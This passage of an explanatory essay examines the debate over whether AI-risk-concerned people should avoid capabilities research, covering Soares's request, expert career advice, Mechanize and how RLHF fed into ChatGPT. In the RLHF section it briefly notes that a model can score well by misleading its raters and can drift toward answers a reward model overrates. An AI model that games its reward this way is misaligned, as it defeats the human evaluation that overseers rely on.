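# Is the norm against AI capabilities research a simple rule or a case-by-case judgement?

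## The request to stop advancing AI capabilities

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, especially work that extends what the best systems can do. Examples include training a larger language model and finding a method that gets more out of the same computing power. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do both. Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, think capabilities are growing too fast for alignment research to keep up, and they advise one another to stay out of capabilities research. The advice has no official wording, and people pass it on in blog posts, forum comments and conversations about careers. They disagree about how much work it covers.

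In this debate, the frontier is the level that the most capable AI systems have reached at a given time. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take AI to match or exceed humans at most work, a level many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shortening timelines, or "burning" them in the field's slang, means bringing that date closer. A capabilities externality is a gain in general AI capability that comes as a side effect of safety or alignment work, as when a tool for inspecting one model helps engineers make the next one stronger. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company has a large counterfactual effect if the job stays unfilled, and a small one if someone equally good takes it a week later.

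### Why the pace matters

The case for the norm rests on timing. Alignment research needs time, nobody knows how much, and faster growth in capabilities takes some of it away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a compact notation for the problem. Write $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ for the typical interval between consequential capability changes reaching deployment, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ for the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. Trouble is possible when

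$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

because new abilities then arrive before anyone has dealt with the last ones. The inequality alone does not prove that the danger is growing. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold a system back until further controls are ready. The gap between capability and control certainly widens only if capability grows faster:

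$$\frac{dC_{\text{AI}}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\text{control}}}{dt}$$

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, made a claim of this stronger kind in TIME magazine in March 2023. He wrote that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead of progress in AI alignment", in a passage that Slashdot reproduced in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* (2023). This is an expert's judgement about the state of a field. It may be right, but it can't be checked by measurement because there is no agreed unit for $C_{\text{control}}$.

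The more modest idea that slowing down gives people useful time has support well outside MIRI. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes the idea as widespread among frontier AI companies and offers a simple model of it. A technology starts in a bad state and may pass into a good one as people build institutions or find technical fixes. The rate of that passage, $\lambda(l,t)$, depends on the scale $l$ of the technology's use and on the time $t$. It never rises with $l$, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. Waiting at a small scale therefore has some value even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

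How much a delay is worth depends on what safety researchers get done during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) simulates several fixed rules for pacing AI, including a ceiling on risk that a controller stays under by slowing development. When safety research was only a quarter as productive as in the paper's fitted model, the ceiling raised the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. With weaker research, the controller has to slow development further, and a lower monthly risk can add up to a larger total over many more months. The figure deserves little weight, because the comparison depends on how one defines the hazard, and different assumptions about safety technology can change whether a rule raises or lowers the risk. But the mechanism is a problem for anyone who treats extra time as good in itself, since the norm also needs the premise that people will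 use the time well.

### Differential technological development

Supporters of the norm often appeal to an older principle, differential technological development. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) doubts that anyone could ban a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal to humanity. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. They should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others, such as vaccines and sensors that could be developed before biological weapons. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) credits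 Bostrom's paper with the term, though not with the concept.

Anyone applying the principle first has to judge whether a technology should be promoted or held back, and thoughtful people have reached different judgements about AI. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with everything else. It could advise on policy, and it could shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous nanobots and an adequate defence. The people who now ask researchers to stop advancing AI apply the same principle and reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because they think nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely.

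It may also be impossible to sort research this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that technologies and their underlying sciences are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the obnoxious ones. He cited attempts to keep secret military science separate from open science, which he thought had never succeeded for more than about five years. A separation that lasts five years would not sustain a permanent ban, but it might be enough for people who want a few more years of alignment research.

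A calculation in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also favours short delays over long ones. The paper distinguishes step risks, which humanity runs once when it first builds something, from state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts. If nobody manages to slow the other dangerous technologies, delaying superintelligence by a year might still lower the total risk, because AI is probably the largest single step risk, but a delay of centuries would probably be unwise. The other technologies would arrive in the meantime, and their combined step risks far outweigh the state risks.

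### What Soares asked for

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, became the best-known advocate of the norm in its plainest form. He had argued part of the case in an earlier note on differential technological development, and Rob Bensinger later wrote up his broader reasons from notes in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (December 2022). On this account, the whole world would ideally pause work that moves it closer to AGI. That option was not available, but any researcher or company could still lengthen timelines by declining to shorten them, whether or not others did the same.

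Soares gave several reasons against doing capabilities work at the time. He doubted that it was likely to lead to a solution to alignment. Where it did help, he thought it helped with research that many people can do in parallel, while the field was short of serial time, the calendar time that some steps take no matter how many people work on them. He also thought researchers already had plenty to study, because their understanding lagged far behind existing systems. He granted that more capable systems would teach researchers new things about alignment. A working AGI tomorrow would make some experiments easier, but he expected it to kill everyone before the experiments were finished.

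The claim about acting alone is the most open to attack. A reader of Soares's later post asked why such a request would have "even a shred of efficacy" when China exists. If a rival makes the same advance a month later, the researcher who abstained has delayed it by at most a month. Bensinger's version withstands this objection because it requires only that small delays add up and that each one helps without any agreement among the parties. Deciding whether the delay is worth giving up the other good the researcher might have done in the job still requires an estimate of the counterfactual effect.

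Soares made the request in his own name on 26 May 2023, in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. He had drafted it well before March, when Yudkowsky's TIME article appeared and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and he did not revise it in light of either. He called it "highly anti-social" to push the frontier with the present approach to building AI, and wrote that people who do so are, "in expectation", helping substantially to destroy everything he loves. "In expectation" means on average over the possible outcomes, so such work could be bad in Soares's sense even if years of it led to no harm.

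Soares addressed the people who push the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He exempted those who push it as a "mournful negative externality to alignment research", meaning people whose safety work advances capabilities as a side effect they regret. He suggested that the people he wanted to stop work instead on understanding how modern AI systems perform as well as they do, preferably in a network whose members commit not to use their insights to advance the frontier before they understand what they are doing. That condition implies he thought even this work could advance capabilities if the results spread.

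He asked for a pause of unstated length, to end when people understood what they were building. He called it "imperative" to build AGI eventually, and Bensinger had reported that MIRI's leaders thought never building it would forfeit nearly all of the future's value.

In the comments, a reader asked him for a decision procedure. Suppose a plan shortens timelines by some amount if it fails, brings the world a tenth of the way to aligned AGI if it works, and has a 20 percent chance of gaining time by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. Should one weigh the expected benefits and harms, while guarding against wishful thinking? The reader was thinking of ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. It may have helped inspire AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a task on its own, because AutoGPT's makers had read about the tests in OpenAI's published description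 of GPT-4. The reader guessed that this had shortened timelines by no more than a few weeks, since plenty of others were building similar programs, and that the benefits of the testing were much larger.

Soares replied that he was making "a basic point" and did not address the calculation. Advancing the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose" seemed bad to him, and he wanted people who were doing it to stop. He was not asking anyone to avoid every action with some probability of advancing the frontier. He said that plenty of alignment research is potentially entangled with capabilities research and may become more so. He added that some alignment researchers strike the balance in ways he would not, but that his request was not addressed to them.

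This clarification drew the sharpest objection in the thread. A commenter who signed as M. Y. Zuo asked what the point of posting it was, then, since nobody who comes across such a post thinks he is the villain. Zuo argued that everyone will conclude that he is one of the mournful exceptions, so the exemption excuses every reader. Another commenter replied that many people regard pushing the frontier as a benefit and say so, and that anyone can stumble on a public blog post. Someone else agreed that the qualifications give people a rationalisation but said that a substantial effect remains.

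The reply is factually right. One participant in the same discussion said that *failing* to advance AI is the antisocial choice, because it prolongs misery that powerful technology could relieve. But this gives the reply only limited support, because people who openly favour faster progress mostly do not share Soares's fear, and a few paragraphs that assert the danger without arguing for it give them little reason to change course. People who do share the fear can claim the exemption, and Soares himself acknowledged that some who simply want to do capabilities research will rationalise it as relevant to alignment. The request applies most clearly to a narrower group who believe the danger is real, work on the frontier anyway, and do not pretend that the work is about safety.

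### How far the norm extends

One reader raised the question in good faith. He was looking for a job, had found safety positions hard to get, especially outside the United States, and was thinking of joining an AI company to gain experience. He accepted that doing research on GPT-5 at OpenAI would advance capabilities, but he was unsure about several jobs further from the models, such as front-end development at the same company. He asked whether he was taking the idea too far, and whether the post's message was simply "Don't do dangerous research".

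Taken literally, Soares's post contains only *a ban on direct frontier work*. The open letter of March 2023 was similarly limited. Bengio explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that the letter did not call for an end to AI development and concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which did not exist yet. The letter's limit depends on how powerful a system is, which an outsider can at least try to check, while Soares's depends on the purpose of the person doing the work, which an outsider can hardly check at all.

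Others have wanted *a ban on any contribution*. Three weeks before Soares's request, Nik Samoylov posted *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* (2023) on the same forum. He asked everyone at Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Meta and similar companies to quit, whatever their job. LessWrong's readers voted his post down to −29 points and Soares's up to 158. Samoylov's tone may explain his score as much as his demand does, since he also told readers that they would die engulfed by sorrow. A rule this broad is easy to apply and has no exemptions that people could use to excuse their work, but it would also empty the companies' alignment teams.

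The remaining possibility is to *weigh each case*, estimating what a project or job does for safety and what it does for capabilities, and comparing the two. A commenter on Soares's post defended this view, writing that the goal is for alignment to advance faster than capabilities, not delay itself. Some work that advances both still serves that goal, he argued, provided that one can be sure of the balance and keep optimism out of the estimate. The forum post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* goes further, giving the example of theory of mind, the ability to model what others think and want. If alignment turns out to need machines with a humanlike version of this ability, alignment researchers have to wait until capabilities research supplies one.

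Soares combined a simple rule with case-by-case judgement. He proposed a blanket prohibition for people who work directly on the frontier, but left alignment researchers to weigh each case themselves, while doubting that all of them do it well. The job hunter belongs to neither group. He could build web pages for OpenAI under a ban on direct frontier work, but not under a ban on any contribution. To judge the case himself, he would need to know how much improving its web pages would speed up the company's research and who would build them if he didn't, and he has no obvious way to find out either.

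## Which jobs count as advancing capabilities

The job hunter who wrote under Soares's *Request* had six jobs in mind. He took the first, research scientist on GPT-5 at OpenAI, to be clearly off limits. The others were:

- front-end development at OpenAI, meaning the part of a product that users see
- infrastructure at a strong company behind the leaders, such as Cohere
- work at a hedge fund that invests in AI
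- work at a start-up that has no models of its own and earns OpenAI money by using theirs
- engineering at Google on something other than AI

A ban on any contribution excludes all six, because each can speed up AI by some route. The other two readings separate them.

| Job | How it could speed up capabilities | Does a ban on direct frontier work permit it? | What weighing the case would turn on |
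|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist on GPT-5 | The research itself | No | What the person adds beyond the next candidate, and any safety gain |
| Front-end developer at OpenAI | More users, revenue and publicity; colleagues have more time for research | Yes | Whether OpenAI could easily fill the post |
| Infrastructure engineer at Cohere | Faster, cheaper training; more competition for the leaders | Yes, while the company stays behind the frontier | Whether its methods spread or it catches up |
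| Hedge fund investing in AI | Capital | Yes | Whether the companies are short of money |
| Start-up using OpenAI's models | Revenue for OpenAI; proof of demand | Yes | How well the product sells |
| Non-AI engineer at Google | Profits that can pay for AI | Yes | Whether Google's AI work lacks money |

The narrow ban permits five of the six jobs, and most of the disagreement is about those five.

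### Products, revenue and investment

One reader told the job hunter to work on applications of existing AI, because making products with the best current systems was not the dangerous part. The reader also told him not to do front-end or infrastructure work for a company that is advancing capabilities. This rule sorts jobs by employer, so it is easy to apply. He could join the start-up but not OpenAI, and Cohere would depend on whether a company trying to catch up counts as advancing capabilities.

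The line is harder to justify by the jobs' effects. The front-end developer and the start-up both help OpenAI mainly by bringing in money, and a successful start-up may bring in more than one developer does. A start-up can switch to another supplier, while a developer inside OpenAI works only for OpenAI, but the job hunter asked about a start-up that does make money for OpenAI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more worried about applications. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he graded activities by how bad they were and told readers to check the grades against their own beliefs about what speeds up AI and what helps align it. Working directly on capabilities and directly funding that work both seemed "maximally bad" to him, and which was worse depended on scale. He thought building applications was less bad than improving the core models, but applications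 attract more funding for the models, so he worried more about the promising ones. He disliked publicity that drives investment, though he thought few people reach a large enough audience to matter. Ordinary use of AI for writing or coding didn't trouble him, and he thought trying to break the systems' safeguards was generally good, because it teaches people more about controlling the systems than about strengthening them.

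The start-up job ranks lower the more successful the start-up is. A list of permitted job titles can't account for this, and the person taking the job usually can't predict how successful the start-up will be.

Mowshowitz's advice on investing also depends on effects. He advised against investing in any AI company that could plausibly be short of funds, but made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which had so much cash that their share price hardly affected what they could spend. The same reasoning would excuse the non-AI engineer at Google, whose work adds a little profit to a company that could already pay for its AI research. It holds only while the company can easily afford its AI plans. The hedge fund is a mixed case, because it gives the company money directly only when it buys newly issued shares rather than shares from another investor.

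### What eleven experts advised

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked 22 people it considered well informed whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that also advance capabilities. It published the 11 answers it received, without names, in *Anonymous advice*. Roughly four of the 11 were against such roles by default, four leaned in favour, and three said it depended on details. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew to hold a range of views, so the even split is weak evidence of how common each view is, and the reasons they gave are more informative.

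Expert 3, one of the opponents, thought the direct effect of capabilities work, bringing catastrophe closer, outweighed every indirect benefit, such as influence on colleagues. Alignment work may get easier once AGI exists, but some of it takes serial time even then. The expert imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that survives only 5 years after AGI arrives. If early progress carries over in full, researchers who start $t$ years before AGI succeed only when

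$$\frac{t}{20}+\frac{5}{10}\geq 1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t\geq 10.$$

In a hypothetical case, alignment researchers need ten years before AGI arrives to do half their work, and can do the other half afterwards. If capabilities research brings AGI forward from ten years away to eight, they fail, even though AGI doubles their speed. The result depends on these invented durations, but the example shows how someone can accept that AGI would help alignment research and still want it to arrive later.

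Expert 5 worried most about drawing others into AI development, which publishing methods, releasing models and making AI companies look profitable all do. This expert advised taking a job only at a company that keeps its research closed and doesn't advance the frontier of capabilities, so the start-up could be a bad choice even if it never trains a model. Expert 9 advised looking at the team as well as the company, since some companies with a bad reputation have sincere alignment teams and some that talk about safety have large teams speeding up capabilities. Expert 7 allowed exceptions when the benefit was large but wanted people to start out sceptical.

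The experts who leaned in favour mostly thought that one person's contribution to capabilities is small. Expert 8 pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to headcount, that person would add about an hour and a half of progress per year. Expert 8 expected the benefits of having a safety-minded person in the field to be much larger, in particular their influence on its norms. Expert 9 said that talent in AI is extremely concentrated and that top researchers account for a large share of progress, which is the main objection to this estimate. An average over conference authors may be about right for a typical graduate student, but it is a poor guide to the contribution of a research scientist on GPT-5.

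Expert 1 thought a junior technical job at a leading company usually does more good than harm because of the skills it teaches. The same expert worried more about some senior roles that involve no research, such as raising money or publicising results, because they do a lot for capabilities and teach little that safety work can use. This is nearly the reverse of the order one would expect from Soares's request. Expert 10 also thought people worry too much about speeding up capabilities, but advised employees to speak up about their company's conduct and not to become so dependent on the job that they couldn't leave. Expert 2 approved of some of this work on the narrower ground that certain approaches to safety are closely tied to capabilities and a complete solution needs them.

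The remaining three experts gave conditions. Expert 4 thought the considerations on each side were about equally strong and worried most about value drift, a gradual change in what a person cares about. Someone might join OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, make friends there, and end up calling the risk overblown without having heard an argument that would have convinced them before they joined. Expert 4 favoured joining to learn for people who keep friends outside the company who worry about AI risk, but favoured joining to lobby from within only for very senior people.

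Expert 6 thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad, and looked instead for work on likely bottlenecks to AGI, above all more efficient training of large models that understand the world. By this standard, the job at Cohere looks worse than the company's place in the AI race suggests, because the leading companies could use a more efficient training method if they learned of it. Most student projects and most applications of machine learning to practical problems look harmless.

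Expert 11 judged jobs by whether they build good faith among the leading companies. In Expert 11's view, a 1 percent reduction in one company's estimate that a rival will betray it would be enough to justify capabilities work there, while a 0.1 percent reduction might not be. Nobody can measure such a change, and Expert 11 seems to have recognised this, advising anyone who doubts their ability to judge these relationships to stay out of capabilities research altogether. Expert 11 therefore supports case-by-case judgement for people who can assess these relationships and a blanket prohibition for everyone else.

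Mowshowitz later told the same organisation, in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, that its guidance on jobs at AI companies was very wrong. He accepted safety roles at a company whose safety work the applicant has checked and found genuine, but rejected capabilities jobs taken to build a career. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is stricter. Its author answers "No" to every engineer who asks about working at a frontier company, arguing that these companies mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines and that none of them is on track to solve alignment. This rule clearly excludes the front-end developer's job, along with jobs on the alignment team.

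### Whether learning the craft counts

The job hunter was considering AI companies to gain experience, a reason people had already argued about under Bensinger's post on Soares's views. One commenter thought the people most likely to follow the advice against capabilities work were newcomers to AI, who would gain most from doing it for a while. He suggested that Yudkowsky spend six months trying to make an AI good at Atari games, and predicted that this would improve his alignment work and make AGI seem less imminent to him.

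Another commenter replied that learning isn't capabilities research in the relevant sense, because it doesn't advance the state of the art. He had spent six months studying machine learning methods without producing anything that shortened timelines. The first commenter thought this missed how people learn. He had often tried ideas for improvements and found that they failed or that someone had already done them. If he had avoided trying them for fear of advancing AGI, he would have understood less and been more frightened, because he would still have believed that improvements were easy to find.

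The two nearly agreed on what people should do in practice. The second commenter accepted that people should try their ideas, and said that anyone who stumbles on a real advance can leave it unpublished and move on. He objected to seeking out important capabilities problems in a job that requires publication, as a doctorate often does, when one could instead reproduce existing results or test how well they hold up. He also rejected the claim that one bright doctoral student has "about zero" effect on timelines. He argued that most individuals have about zero effect on alignment too, so the claim would apply to both kinds of work.

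He was right about that, but the argument supports taking a job to learn as much as it supports the norm. If the harm from advancing capabilities and the gain in skill are both tiny, the larger one should decide, and early in a career that is probably the gain in skill. The balance changes once the learner is good enough to make advances and the employer wants to use them.

### The case against withdrawal

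*I Would Have Solved Alignment* (October 2023) argues against the norm as a whole. It separates three ways of slowing AI: governments can force everyone to slow down, companies can agree to, or individuals who worry about AI can stay out of the field. Unlike a government ban, individual withdrawal removes only the people who care about the danger and leaves the work to everyone else.

The post lists several drawbacks. The companies that build the most capable systems would employ fewer cautious people. They would also hire fewer alignment researchers, in a field that already has more qualified applicants than jobs, and researchers outside these companies would have less access to computing power and the newest models. Public warnings would also be less effective, because governments listen to prominent AI researchers, and if everyone worried about AI leaves the field, the remaining experts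 will tell governments there is no problem.

In return, humanity gets a delay, though the post gives no estimate of its length. A commenter under Bensinger's post had guessed that if the 20 percent of capabilities researchers most concerned about alignment all left, progress would slow by 5 to 10 percent, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and about half of progress comes from computing power. At that rate, an AGI ten years away would arrive about six months to a year later. One person's departure would delay it far less. Still, someone who shares Expert 3's view of serial time might think a year's delay is worth a great deal.

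One reader thought the claim about credibility was nearly backwards, because warnings from people whose salaries depend on building AGI look less trustworthy. He argued that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent academics who warn about AI, gain credibility from *not* working at the top companies. The post's author replied that both had earned their standing by publishing AI research, and that because the norm discourages such work, future professors would be people who don't care about the risk. The reader thought that effect would take decades, longer than he expected to have. Both could be right, since Russell and Bengio show that warnings from outside the companies can carry weight, but not that they can do so without a career in AI research.

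Another reader compared the situation to joining Shell to push for renewable energy. Critics say such projects improve oil companies' reputations, which helps them keep drilling, and safety departments could do the same for AI companies. The reader was sceptical of changing institutions from within but knew of no strong evidence either way, and nobody in the discussion supplied any.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wanted people to weigh each case, and asked the author how far the argument went. The author had first called for an unbiased comparison of harms and benefits, but replied that most people would do better to leave one of the harms, shorter timelines, out of their thinking completely and ask only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes objected that some actions shorten timelines a great deal for little benefit, and that nobody can spot them after deciding in advance not to look.

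Lost alignment jobs are the most concrete downside in Soares's post, and the job hunter was an example. A reader of the post proposed that alignment organisations hire far more people, just to keep them out of capabilities research. Someone objected that this would reward people for threatening to go into capabilities, and said conversations in the field made this a practical worry. The first reader suggested paying slightly less than they could earn elsewhere, to reduce the incentive to make such threats. Either way, someone has to pay for the jobs, and without them, people who want to do safety work but can't get hired give up the most by following the norm.

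### The reaction to Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims at "the full automation of the economy". He had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined him at Mechanize. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the company described its potential market as the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

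That word implies a shared cause. Mechanize's founders expect automation to bring explosive growth and higher living standards, and their defenders said that Epoch had never been a safety organisation. If so, the founders broke no promise, and Soares would have had to persuade them of the danger before his request could sway them. But the purpose of their work is clear. A ban on direct frontier work would cover Mechanize if it makes training material meant to let other companies' models do whole jobs, even if it never trains a record-breaking model itself.

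Another critic took the announcement as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding frontier capabilities work. The founders' career move is weak evidence for this, since people can change jobs even if their earlier results helped no one build anything. But the complaint extends the norm to publishing measurements and forecasts of AI progress, which the job hunter's list leaves out. A good forecast can help a regulator prepare and also help a company decide what to build.

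That October, the founders defended their choice in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that someone will inevitably build AI agents that fully replace human workers, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that merely assist. They wrote that the only real choice is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. This extends the front-end developer's excuse, that someone else would do the job anyway, to a whole technology. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejected this determinism and argued that people can still influence which technologies come first.

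The founders' argument doesn't rebut the norm, even if they are right that full automation is certain. Soares wanted AGI built eventually, but asked people not to bring it closer before anyone understands how to control it. The founders accept that people can still affect when the technology arrives, since they offer a choice between speeding it up and waiting.

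## Training with human feedback and the launch of ChatGPT

Mechanize's founders openly want to speed up automation, whereas the people who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) wanted to make AI safer. But OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into AI. Soares's exemption for alignment researchers who regret the side effects of their work would probably have covered RLHF's developers. Their case is unusual because one of the main developers has estimated the harm in days, and a critic has responded with his own figures.

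### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It can then continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. InstructGPT, the version of RLHF that OpenAI published in 2022, corrects this in three steps.

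1. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score.
3. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

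In the second step, engineers fit the scores $r$ so that they predict people's choices. The probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins about 73 percent of the time. In the third step, the algorithm pushes up the average value of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

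where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this step began. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without it, the language model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model learned only from ordinary ones.

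The method appeals to alignment researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour they couldn't define or demonstrate. Its weakness is that it rewards whatever raters *think* is good, so a model that misleads them can score well. Paul Christiano, its main advocate among alignment researchers, expected this problem and saw RLHF as a first step towards methods that would deal with it.

### From an alignment project to a product

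Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before joining thought the idea impractical because human judgements were expensive, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He considered a demonstration with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive. In the experiments that followed, people watched pairs of short clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and chose the better clip in each pair.

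Christiano then wanted to apply the method to language models. He hoped to have a prototype of iterated amplification by about the end of 2018. In this scheme, people judge difficult work with the help of AI systems. An early attempt in mid-2017 looked too weak to be worth scaling up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first project on language models in 2019, while colleagues were building GPT-2. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some team members then began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory.

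ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes this history in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT in 2021. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research, on the grounds that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Someone on the team at the time later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF, and ChatGPT left out the unreliable browsing. In a comment under Ngo's post, a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was a poor reason for the project.

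OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and said they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### Christiano's defence

In January 2023 Christiano explained why he still stood behind the work. He argued that researchers can't get far on harder alignment problems until someone has built the simple solution and studied how it fails. Warnings that RLHF will eventually break down don't persuade many people if nobody has tried it. Several more ambitious proposals also need the same components, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. He also worried that a field that avoided everything useful might do no engineering at all, and would then be bad at putting its ideas into practice.

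As for the harm, he thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and engineers had cruder ways to fix obvious faults. He expected safety research to contribute only a small part of AI progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up progress. In another discussion he guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects entirely, they would accelerate overall progress by less than 1 percent. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would lead to a more abrupt jump in capabilities later (the overhang argument).

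He compared withholding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them. The comparison fairly describes people who want AI to remain unhelpful so that it stays unpopular, but it doesn't address the objection of those who think RLHF is fine in itself and object only to the investment it attracts.

Christiano supported case-by-case judgement. He didn't claim that all RLHF research is good, and he wanted each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. Much later he estimated the effect of his own work on both RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He would "wildly guess" that this work put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI a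 few days closer.

The two figures are consistent, since four years is about 1,460 days and 0.3 percent of that is a little over four days. But this confirms only the arithmetic, and the few tenths of a percent is still a guess by the person whose work is in question.

### What ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the claim that RLHF mattered little commercially. He wrote that it was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved the underlying model considerably between the two. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its design as a conversational assistant, its easy access, and the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead trained the model by supervised learning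 on good dialogues.

Ngo calls this defence suspect, citing OpenAI's report that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result would show that reinforcement learning adds a great deal to imitation, which Christiano denied.

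The InstructGPT paper describes a different comparison, in which the 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the *original* 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such fine-tuning. This famous result therefore measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the human demonstrations, and doesn't show how much the third step contributed. The misreading probably comes from the paper's opening chart, which plots how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

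The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Ngo that the small model had probably overfitted to its labelers, meaning it had learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it. Ngo at first thought this changed little, then conceded in the comments that overfitting could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

Two later models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that found real but modest differences. One user found the older model's dialogues unimpressive and ChatGPT's clearly better, though he said he might have prompted the older model badly. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data,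 so the training method may not explain all of the differences.

Even a clean comparison would leave open what counts as RLHF. The older model had already learned from human ratings, but without reinforcement learning. If RLHF means any training on human ratings, both models used it, and the difference between them understates what the research contributed. Christiano's claim that supervised training would have done as well is easier to defend if RLHF means only reinforcement learning on human ratings.

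Habryka found more support in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. He took Sydney as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, and thought it too erratic to sell. He acknowledged relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, while Ngo states this as fact. A participant who accepted the guess still blamed poor training data, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. The episode suggests that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of commercial value, since a company also needs its model to behave when users try to provoke it.

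### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about 10 billion dollars of extra investment in capabilities research, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this far too high and asked how much total investment Habryka had in mind. Habryka put the total for 2023 at 200 to 500 billion dollars, including what large companies spend internally, so the increase was

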